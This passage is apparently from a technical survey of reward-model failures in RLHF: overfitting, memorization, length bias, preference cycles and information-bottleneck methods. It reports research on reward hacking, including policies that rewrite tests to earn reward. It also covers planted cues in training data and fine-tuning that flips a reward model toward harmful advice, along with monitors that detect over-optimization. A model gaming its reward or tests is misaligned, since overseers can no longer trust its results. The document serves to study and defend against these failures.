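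If comparisons with C made up a fixed share of the data, the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones as the data grew. The proof prevents this by making these comparisons a smaller share of larger datasets. Real preference data is similar because new prompts bring new responses, and most responses appear in only a few comparisons, often one.

Statisticians have known about the underlying problem since 1957, when Ford derived the exact condition for finite Bradley-Terry scores to exist. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, discuss the cases in which the fitted probabilities become 0 or 1. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes Ford's condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the response it beat. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if every response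 can be reached from every other by following the arrows. A response that was compared only once has a single arrow, either in or out, so it always breaks the condition.

A neural reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, so raising response C's score also affects the scores of similar responses. This gives some protection against overfitting. But a large network can often still rank every training pair correctly, and it can then lower the loss just by scaling up all its scores.

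### Stopping early and softening the labels

The usual advice to train on each pair only once makes sense in this example. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent makes each response's score proportional to its wins minus its defeats. A has 730 wins and 271 defeats, a difference of 459. B's difference is −460 and C's is 1, so A gets the highest score even though C beat it.

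One step also leaves the scores far from their correct values. Iterative data smoothing is meant to allow longer training. After each pass through the data, it replaces the label $y$ of every pair, which starts at 1 for the response that won, with a mixture of the old label and the model's own prediction:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_t + \beta\,\sigma\big(r_{t+1}(a) - r_{t+1}(a')\big)$$

Here $a$ is the response that won, $a'$ is the one that lost, and $\beta$ sets how fast the labels change (unrelated to the KL penalty). Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7, the value Zhu and colleagues used for neural networks, and after the first pass the model gives the winner of a rare comparison a 52 percent chance of winning. The label drops from 1 to 0.66. If the next prediction is 54 percent, it drops to 0.58. The label soon approaches one half and then barely affects the scores. For pairs that annotators compare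 often, the scores move much faster, so with a suitable $\beta$ the model learns the right probability before the labels have changed much.

This only works for a limited time. Zhu and colleagues prove that scores and labels both stop changing only when all scores are equal and all labels are one half. Training for long enough would therefore erase even the comparison of A with B. The method needs a period in which the model has learned the frequent pairs and their labels haven't yet moved close to one half.

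To test the method on language models, Zhu and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights, in place of human annotators, to label comparisons from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion weights on these labels. The models trained the ordinary way started to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss with smoothing kept falling until it leveled off. They then trained a small policy against each kind of reward model and scored it with the 6-billion-weight model. The score began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one.

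The simulated annotators made only random errors, so the experiment did not test the method against systematic bias. Zhu and colleagues go too far in calling rare comparisons the root cause of over-optimization, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that bias may contribute. If annotators favor padded summaries in thousands of comparisons, the reward model will learn that preference before smoothing has any effect on it.

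Later remedies also keep the scores finite. Label smoothing, for example, can set the target for every winner at 90 percent instead of 100, so the loss is lowest at a lead of 2.2 points. *GRAM* (2025) used its own version of label smoothing in a reward model that outputs its judgments as text, and accuracy rose from 68.4 to 70.6 percent in one test and from 82.1 to 83.6 percent in another. DPO has the same weakness as reward models because its loss also keeps falling as the implied lead grows. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an alternative called IPO, which penalizes the squared distance between the implied lead and a fixed target of one half. In a small artificial problem, DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term that rules out predicted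 probabilities of 1, and presents this as a guarantee against over-optimization. But a reward model with finite scores can still score padded summaries highest.

### Measuring what a reward model has stored

The theory predicts that single comparisons can leave a deep mark, but not which ones do so in practice. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model many times with different pairs left out. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the difference that a pair's presence in the training data makes to the prediction for that pair:

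$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 95 percent chance of being preferred when it has trained on the pair and a 40 percent chance when it hasn't. The pair's memorization score is then 0.55. A pair with 95 and 93 percent scores 0.02, because the model could have predicted the preference from the other pairs. A pair with 10 percent in both cases scores 0 even though the model gets it wrong, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyze the two probabilities separately.

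Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets drawn from its dataset and was missing from the other 5. Each subset contained either all of a person's pairs or none of them, so that the model couldn't learn that person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the ones left out.

One dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who scored responses from 21 chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100. The other, Community, has 137,000 pairs in English from people in India and the United States, who chose the best of four responses from Llama 3.3 70B. Verhoeven and colleagues started the reward models from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and trained them with LoRA for three passes, deliberately too many, so that they could observe memorization. Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one pass, at 65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on Community, and fell to 63 and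 69 percent by the end.

To find out what kinds of pairs the models memorized, the researchers described each response by 84 features, such as its length, emotional tone and politeness, and whether it refused the request. They also used information from the datasets, such as which chatbot wrote the response and how old the user was. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's two probabilities, and its memorization, from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The network explained 56 percent of the variance in the probabilities for trained pairs on PRISM and 63 percent on Community. For held-out pairs it explained 52 and 38 percent, and for memorization 39 and 33 percent.

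The next table shows how much some groups of features influenced these predictions, with larger numbers meaning more influence. The numbers are average Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it.

| Features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly people preferred the chosen response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
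| Which chatbot wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Who the user was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Complying, refusing and similar behaviors | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

### Memory goes to the easy pairs

When people clearly preferred one response, training on the pair made the reward model very confident about it, but hardly better at recognizing such clear preferences in held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory. They argue that an ideal reward model would judge obvious pairs by general rules and memorize the difficult ones.

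Some of this memorization may only be increased confidence. If the model gives the chosen response a 70 percent probability of being preferred when the pair is held out and 99 percent when the pair is in the training data, the pair's memorization is 0.29, although the model ranks it correctly both times. The Bradley-Terry loss should produce this effect because it keeps decreasing as the gap between the two rewards widens, even after the ranking is correct.

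The loss function is another possible cause of the PRISM result. For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues used a loss with a term for how strongly the user preferred the chosen response. They took it from the Llama 2 developers, who had found that it helps when responses are clearly different and hurts when they are similar. But the reward models for Community were trained without this term, and preference strength had even more influence there, so the loss can't be the whole explanation.

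It is also debatable whether a reward model should memorize preferences between responses with nearly equal scores. If a user scored two responses 61 and 60, the label may be mostly noise. Difficult pairs are worth memorizing only if users would give the same preference when asked again, and neither dataset was designed to test that.

### Familiar chatbots and recruitment waves

On PRISM, memorization depended most on which chatbot wrote the response. The reward model never received the chatbots' names, but it could recognize their styles. Its average scores ranked the 21 chatbots much as users did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. When a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular chatbot, the model did much worse on that pair when it was held out of training, so it had to memorize the pair to fit it.

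Similarly, on Community, the reward models poorly predicted the preferences of users who had at most finished secondary school unless the models had trained on those preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or choice of topics. However, nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people, so the effects of education and recruitment round can't be separated in this data.

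This kind of shortcut raises a reward model's score on an ordinary held-out test, because the same 21 chatbots wrote the test responses. The rule "responses in this style usually win" works on PRISM but may be useless for comparing two summaries by a new model. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole chatbots or groups of users instead of random pairs.

### Length works until it doesn't

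Length and complexity had about twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on trained ones. The reward models used "longer is better" as a default for new pairs and memorized the exceptions. A separate analysis of the language model's representations of the responses before reward training found the same pattern on PRISM. The chosen responses were typically long, neutral and compliant where accuracy was high on both trained and held-out pairs, but brief, sometimes a single word, where it was high only on trained pairs.

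Refusals followed this pattern too. The reward models readily predicted that people would prefer a response that did what they asked, but had to memorize the cases where people preferred a refusal. Sycophancy had little influence on either dataset.

With only five runs per held-out pair, the estimates for single pairs are noisy. The features show which kinds of pairs are associated with memorization, but they don't prove what the reward model computes. A smaller version of the experiment on PRISM, with a 3-billion-weight model, gave closely correlated results, and the larger model memorized slightly more.

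Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, show how strong such a default can become. In open preference datasets, people choose the longer response only 56 to 63 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model in the usual way and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles. Accuracy was 87.6 percent when the correct answer was more elaborate, 70.6 percent when the styles matched, and 42.4 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

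They reduced this bias without collecting new preferences, by giving some training pairs more weight. To find the right pairs, they sampled weights near the trained model, much as one does to estimate the LLC, and computed a quantity called susceptibility:

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_{\text{pair}} - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on part of RM-Bench, $\ell_{\text{pair}}$ is the loss on one training pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. If sampled model weights with a low loss on a certain pair also tend to have a low loss on the hard questions, then giving that pair more weight in training should improve the model on hard questions. Wang and colleagues calculated how to weight the training pairs to make the model better on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones, then retrained the model from scratch.

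Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard questions and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, so the average barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had stopped using style as a clue, since style gives the right answer on every easy question. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to choose the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly in a model from another family, so they seem to reflect something about the data and not just one network. The geometry around a trained model contains usable information about shortcuts, but Wang and colleagues needed a benchmark that already separated style from correctness to extract it.

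### Two rewards from the same network

A reward model's errors also depend on how it computes the reward. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, uses the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, the list of numbers the network produces after reading the whole prompt and response. DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, depends on how much more probable the response is under the policy $\pi$ than under its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

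Implicit reward models often rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), a DPO-trained model with 8 billion weights averaged 55.4 percent, while four explicit models of similar size averaged 62 to 70 percent, but these models had different training data. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same language models, with the same pairs and the same loss, and changed only how the reward is computed.

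Razin and colleagues first prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them, which is often harder. A popular explanation had suggested otherwise, because the model can raise the reward of a correct answer only by making that answer more probable. They show that the model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ points above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 1$, a model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could achieve this separation while still writing one less than three times in a billion.

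They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit each point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3 percent of new cases, and the explicit one did so in 98.0 percent. However, the implicit model couldn't produce any correct routes.

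The explanation that held up is that implicit reward models depend more on the exact words. If only the last layer changes, one training step on a pair $(y_c, y_r)$ changes the explicit reward of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}\rangle$$

The reward rises if the new response's representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Representations largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response gains reward too. For an implicit reward, this kind of similarity is multiplied by factors that depend on the individual tokens, and these factors can be negative when the tokens differ. For example, making "Yes" more probable as the first word of an answer makes other words less probable, and these may include "Certainly".

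Razin and colleagues prove that in the extreme case where responses are one token long and the representations stay fixed, an implicit reward model remains at 50 percent accuracy on tokens it hasn't trained on, however good the representations are. An explicit reward model can rank those tokens correctly.

They then trained real models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100 percent accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2 percent accurate. That is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit models prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

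More realistic data gave smaller differences in most cases, and some went the other way. These are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
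| Math | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, explicit and implicit models did equally well on new pairs from the same source, but the implicit ones were close to guessing on the other math benchmark. Held-out tests from the training source can therefore miss a failure to generalize. Dependence on exact words doesn't explain why implicit models did better on math and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. They ruled out two other causes of the implicit models' weakness. Training explicit models on the representations of every token in the response didn't remove the gap, and neither did dropping the reference model from the implicit reward.

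### Preferences that no single score can fit

Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models failed partly because they scored responses by length or by the chatbot's style, and so treated different responses as alike. A richer representation could distinguish more responses, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this has a drawback when annotators disagree.

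Suppose a third of annotators rank three summaries A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit the first two preferences, A's score must be $\log 2$ above B's, and B's must be $\log 2$ above C's. This puts A's score $2\log 2$ above C's, but the third preference requires it to be $\log 2$ below C's. The best fit with a single score per summary rates all three equally and predicts 50 percent for each pair.

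Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled preferences, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{distinctions lost}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{disagreement with any single score}}$$

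Here $\bar p$ is the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average of that share over all pairs with the same representation under $\phi$, and $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If a representation treats all responses as identical, it loses every distinction between them, but a single score fits what remains perfectly. Separating all responses preserves these distinctions, along with every preference cycle, which a single score can't fit. Dong and colleagues prove that as a representation gets richer, a lower bound on the first part falls and a lower bound on the second rises. A similar result holds for DPO.

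The three summaries show a limit of this argument. If the representation separates all three, the excess loss is about 0.057 nats per pair, all of it in the second part. If it doesn't separate A from C, the excess loss is the same, but all of it is in the first part. The richer representation has only moved the loss from one part to the other. In general, a richer representation never raises the lowest loss a reward model can reach, because the model can ignore the extra distinctions.

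In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot conversations, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. Preference cycles alone can't produce this pattern if each richer representation keeps all the distinctions of the coarser ones and the reward fits as well as possible. The cause may be imperfect fitting, or richer representations that lose some of those distinctions. Splitting the loss still helps interpret reward-model error, because it shows that some of the loss comes from disagreement between people and would remain with any amount of data.

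They also show that repeatedly training the representation and reward together isn't guaranteed to find the best level of detail. Each round of their process shifts the responses toward those with high reward, and the process can stop only when all remaining responses have the same reward. This result applies to repeated optimization without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show that a single round of reward training fails.

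### Complexity and cues

Scores that grow without limit are mostly a problem of scale. Multiplying every score by ten takes only three or four bits to describe, but a measure that depends on the size of the outputs, such as input sensitivity, could make this overconfidence look like a more complicated rule.

Memorized exceptions are a better target for complexity measures, because a rule such as "longer is better, except for these 5,000 pairs" takes many more bits to describe than the rule alone. Verhoeven and colleagues' training curves suggest that a simple measure, the gradient norm, might detect the exceptions. The loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass through the data, as one would expect if the model had memorized pairs from earlier passes, and during the first three passes the gradient norm jumped at the same points. But all 25 runs memorized their data, so nobody knows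 whether the gradient norm would have stayed lower in a run that didn't.

The rest of the evidence is about cues such as "longer is better." That rule has a very short description, so removing the stored exceptions would leave a simpler reward model that still favors padded summaries. Razin and colleagues' two types of reward model had nearly the same number of weights and the same training data, which both could fit perfectly, but they differed in which new responses they treated as similar to the old ones. Limiting the detail in a representation might remove some stored exceptions, but it could just as well remove information about quality and keep information about length. A complexity measure might therefore help a developer notice that a reward model has trained for too long. The developer would still need pairs in which the better response is shorter to find out whether the model has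 learned to score quality or length.

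## Does compressing a reward model's representations make it more reliable?

Compression helps in some tests, mostly by keeping random label errors and weakly predictive cues out of the reward. It gives only partial protection against a cue that strongly predicts what annotators choose. Developers also can't judge whether a reward model's preferences are good from the amount of compression. In one recent experiment, training separately on polite and harmful medical advice compressed a reward model almost equally, but only the harmful advice reversed its preferences.

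### Keeping only what predicts a preference

A reward model computes its score from a representation that comes from a general language model, so the representation also reflects topic, tone, formatting and much else that shouldn't affect the score. Limiting the representation during training to information that predicts people's choices is meant to remove these irrelevant cues and give a policy less to exploit.

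Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried this with the information bottleneck, a method based on mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average amount that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$, in bits or nats. If $X$ is a pair of responses, $Y$ the annotator's choice and $S$ the compressed representation, the objective is

$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

The first term is the information $S$ contains about the choice. The second is the additional information $S$ contains about the responses once the choice is known, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that additional information is penalized. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.

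Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM trains on a bound. An added layer turns the language model's output into up to 128 means $\mu$ and as many standard deviations $\tau$. Training draws random noise $\epsilon$, computes $s = \mu + \tau\epsilon$, and passes $s$ to a small network that outputs the reward. The loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(s_c) - r(s_r)\big) + \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_c,\tau_c^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_r,\tau_r^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)\Big]$$

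The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the rest penalizes precision. For a single number, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \tau^2 - 1 - \ln\tau^2)$. It is zero if $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ for every response, in which case the number is pure noise. If $\mu = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$ for some response, the number carries specific information about that response and the penalty is 3.8 nats.

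Whether compression removes a cue such as length depends on how well the cue predicts the labels. If annotators choose the longer of two summaries 60 percent of the time, knowing which is longer provides 0.03 bits of information about their choice and takes 1 bit to store. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for storing that bit is about 0.10 bits, so the best representation leaves length out. If annotators choose the longer summary 70 percent of the time, length provides 0.12 bits, which is more than the penalty, so the representation keeps it.

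In the open preference datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, people chose the longer response 56 to 63 percent of the time, so a bottleneck trained on them could plausibly remove length as a cue. But it would also remove an equally weak sign of quality, because the objective ranks cues only by how well they predict the choices in the data. The objective also penalizes only the amount of information that reaches the reward, not how hard that information was to compute, and a rough word count takes very few bits.

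### Gains that depend on the test

To observe over-optimization directly, Miao and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges. It labeled pairs of responses, and in one version of the data they flipped a quarter of the labels. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and a policy against each one. With an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion weights, the true reward (the large model's score) eventually fell while the proxy reward (the smaller model's score) rose, but with InfoRM both kept rising. The flipped labels made over-optimization much worse with the ordinary model but hardly affected InfoRM.

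This is the result one would hope for, since a randomly flipped label is an exception that takes many bits to store. But like Zhu and colleagues' test of label smoothing, the simulation leaves out systematic bias. If the simulated annotator scored padded responses higher, those higher scores counted as true reward.

In the experiments with real human preferences, GPT-4 judged the outputs. On summaries of forum posts, the policy trained with InfoRM won 70.4 percent of comparisons against the one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 11.6 percent. InfoRM policies also wrote shorter answers. But InfoRM barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source. Accuracy went from 73.6 to 73.7 percent for helpfulness and from 72.3 to 72.7 percent for harmlessness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 40.6 to 46.9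 percent.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the work with four language models. InfoRM improved reward-model accuracy less with Qwen2.5, a newer model, where accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 53.9 to 54.5 percent. InfoRM also didn't stop over-optimization on prompts that test harmlessness, where policies still got worse late in training. On those prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM for Qwen2.5, winning 37.8 percent of comparisons and losing 29.7 percent.

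InfoRM did less well in an outside test. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 against several reward models. Its average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning was 62.83 before reinforcement learning, 62.80 after training with InfoRM, and 66.20 after training with their own method.

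These averages are weak evidence about reward hacking, which such benchmarks don't measure. They also depend heavily on one trivia test, where scores ranged from 31 to 56 percent. Without it, the three averages are 66.6, 66.8 and 67.5. A policy is unlikely to learn that much trivia from 20,000 general prompts, so the gap in trivia scores may reflect how it words its answers.

### Telling the reward model which cue to ignore

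Li and colleagues ran a more relevant test by planting a cue. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to responses in 80 percent of the training data, and 70 percent of the time they added it to the preferred response. They then tested each reward model on clean pairs and on pairs where only the worse response contained the phrase. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4 percent on the clean pairs to 79.7 percent on the others, while InfoRM's fell from 86.4 to 84.0 percent. The bottleneck therefore prevented about two thirds of the drop, even though InfoRM's training did not identify the phrase as something to ignore.

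Li and colleagues argue that general compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias, and the objective supports them. Their alternative penalizes the information that the reward carries about a named cue $b$:

$$\max\; I(\text{predicted preference};\, \text{responses}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\, b)$$

A small network predicts from the reward model's representation which response is longer, and training makes this prediction harder. On the planted phrase, accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 86.2 percent. The effect on real length bias was modest, with the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench falling from 0.533 to 0.468. The ordinary model had learned to favor longer responses even though the preferred responses in its training data were shorter on average, so the bias may come partly from the language model it started from.

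The drawback is that a developer has to know the cue in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by splitting the representation in two. The reward uses only the first part, which also has a bottleneck. The second part is meant to hold irrelevant attributes such as length. An opposing network is trained to predict preferences from the second part, while training also removes the information that makes this possible. It must still be possible to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together.

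Yang and colleagues report that their reward model is less sensitive to length and flattery, but it is hard to see why their objective would have this effect. If annotators favor long responses, length predicts preference, so the opposing network pushes information about length out of the second part of the representation. The reconstruction requirement then pushes that information toward the first part, where it can affect the reward. Only the bottleneck counteracts this, as in InfoRM.

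Separating good cues from bad ones without labels requires further assumptions about how the data was generated. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) model text as generated by hidden spurious and non-spurious variables, and prove that the non-spurious ones can be identified within that model. The proof does not establish whether real preference data fits the model.

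### Outliers as an alarm

InfoRM's compressed space can also help detect over-optimization. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to flag over-optimized responses, checking for excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and repetitive text. When they plotted responses in the compressed space, the flagged ones mostly lay far from anything the policy produced before reinforcement learning. This pattern appeared on all 16 datasets they tried.

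Their Cluster Separation Index turns this into a number. One groups the trained policy's responses into clusters $C_i$, finds the center $c_i$ of each, measures the distance from that center to the nearest response $s$ from the starting policy, and adds up the distances weighted by cluster size:

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i| \cdot \min_{s}\|c_i - s\|$$

If 100 summaries form one cluster whose center is 0.1 from the nearest old summary, the index is 10. If ten of them then turn into repetitive padding 5 units away, the index rises to 59, with 9 from the other 90 summaries and 50 from the ten padded ones. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

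They also found that the index may not work in a standard reward model's representation, where responses are more spread out and outliers aren't necessarily over-optimized. To monitor a policy that trains against a standard reward model, a developer has to train an InfoRM as well and run the policy's responses through it, which is how they found the jump at step 600.

The 2025 version replaces the index with one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a response is relative to the normal spread in each direction:

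$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses. If those responses have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving one unit gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The Euclidean distance would be 1 in both cases. In a test with Llama 2, Euclidean distance failed to separate over-optimized responses from normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same when the coordinates are stretched or mixed, so it avoids the rescaling problem that affects sharpness.

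The new index is the share of responses so distant that a bell curve would produce them less than 1 percent of the time. It stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues confirmed that outliers in a standard reward model are an unreliable sign.

An outlier is an unusual response, but not necessarily a bad one. A policy that learned to add a useful caveat to every summary might look just as unusual as one that learned to pad. The index can also miss failures, because it is computed only from what the compressed representation retains. If the bottleneck has removed information about length, a policy that learned to pad while training against a different reward model may not look unusual.

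A detector trained to recognize exploits doesn't need over-optimized responses to be outliers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a policy that searches for ways to exploit a fixed reward model. A second network learns to recognize these exploits from the reward model's representations, then reduces the reward for suspicious responses when the real policy is trained. The detector can work with an ordinary reward model, but its training covers only the exploits that the first policy found.

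### Same compression, opposite preferences

A compact representation like InfoRM's is not by itself a sign of a good reward model. Puri and Prakash (2026) provide a counterexample in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They fine-tuned two strong open reward models, one based on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen3, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. In each pair, the answer labeled as better gave plausible but harmful advice, and the other gave sound advice. As a control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labeled as better.

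The test set had 799 new pairs in eight domains, written by a different language model so that the reward models couldn't rely on the first one's style. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model scored the sound answer higher in every pair. After medical training, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86.0 percent of pairs from the seven other domains, ranging from 55 percent for relationships to 100 percent for home safety. After financial training, the figure was 97.3 percent. This is a reward-model version of emergent misalignment, which researchers first found in policies.

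Puri and Prakash then measured the angle between the representations of the sound and harmful answers to each question at the last token, where the model computes its reward. The table compares the Llama-based reward model with the language model it came from, which was trained with DPO on the same harmful pairs. The language model counts as preferring an answer if it gives that answer a higher average probability per token.

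| Model and training | Angle between sound and harmful answers | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model before fine-tuning | 27.6° | 0% |
| Reward model, polite answers | about 4° | 9.5% |
| Reward model, harmful answers | about 3.5° | 86 to 97% in other domains |
| Language model before DPO | 19.0° | 24.8% |
| Language model, DPO on harmful answers | 51.0 to 56.4° | 66.8 to 71.2% |

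The angle shrank by nearly the same amount whether the reward model learned politeness or harm. The angle grew with DPO, but the preferences still moved toward harm. In the Qwen-based reward model, the angle also shrank in both cases, from 31.3° to 8–12° with harmful training and to 8° with the control.

The direction of the representations explains the difference. A reward model of this kind computes its score from the angle $\alpha$ between the representation $h$ and a fixed list of weights $w$:

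$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

Before fine-tuning, sound answers had an average angle of 77.9° and harmful ones 92.8°, so sound answers scored about 37 points higher. Polite training reduced this 14.9° difference to 1.2° and the score lead to 3 points. After harmful training, harmful answers had the smaller angle by 1.1° to 1.4° and scored about 3 points higher. The politely trained reward model still ranks most pairs correctly, while the harmfully trained ones rank most of them wrongly, even though the angle differences in these models are less than 3° apart.

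Compression also came before the shift toward harmful answers. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference in angle to $w$ had shrunk by 70 percent in the Llama-based model, but the model still scored the harmful answer higher in only 3 to 8 percent of pairs.

This doesn't refute InfoRM, because a small angle between representations doesn't mean they carry little information. InfoRM adds noise, which blurs representations that lie close together. An ordinary reward model adds none, so it can distinguish answers 4° apart as reliably as answers 28° apart, and under the Bradley-Terry model a 3-point lead in reward still means a 95 percent preference. The experiment does rule out using the amount of compression as a test of quality. A bottleneck wouldn't have prevented the reversal, because harmfulness was the feature that predicted the labels.

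An ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed much. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 percent after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both versions still outscored the unmodified Qwen-based model, which got 77.9. The decline was somewhat clearer on the safety questions, where scores fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points. The spread of rewards on those questions also shrank 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as in the control, but a developer would need a harmless control run to notice that.

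On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, however, the retrained versions preferred the harmful answer in only 17 and 37 percent of pairs. Puri and Prakash ran most settings only once, and both reward models came from the same developer. They also didn't train a policy against the reversed reward models, so the danger to policies is likely but untested.

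### Using the policy's own states

A fixed reward model, compressed or not, has to score responses that differ more and more from its training data. Two methods from 2026 also use the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a response. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applies this to coding tasks where a model can earn the reward by rewriting the tests. It calculates how strongly the hidden states represent the idea of a shortcut, and gives high-scoring attempts less weight in training when that signal is strong.

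*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's hidden states to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. Its method, R2M, adds a small attention layer that combines the reward model's representation of a response with the policy's hidden states for it. The policy's states get more weight as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains only the new layer and the final scoring layer on these preference pairs.

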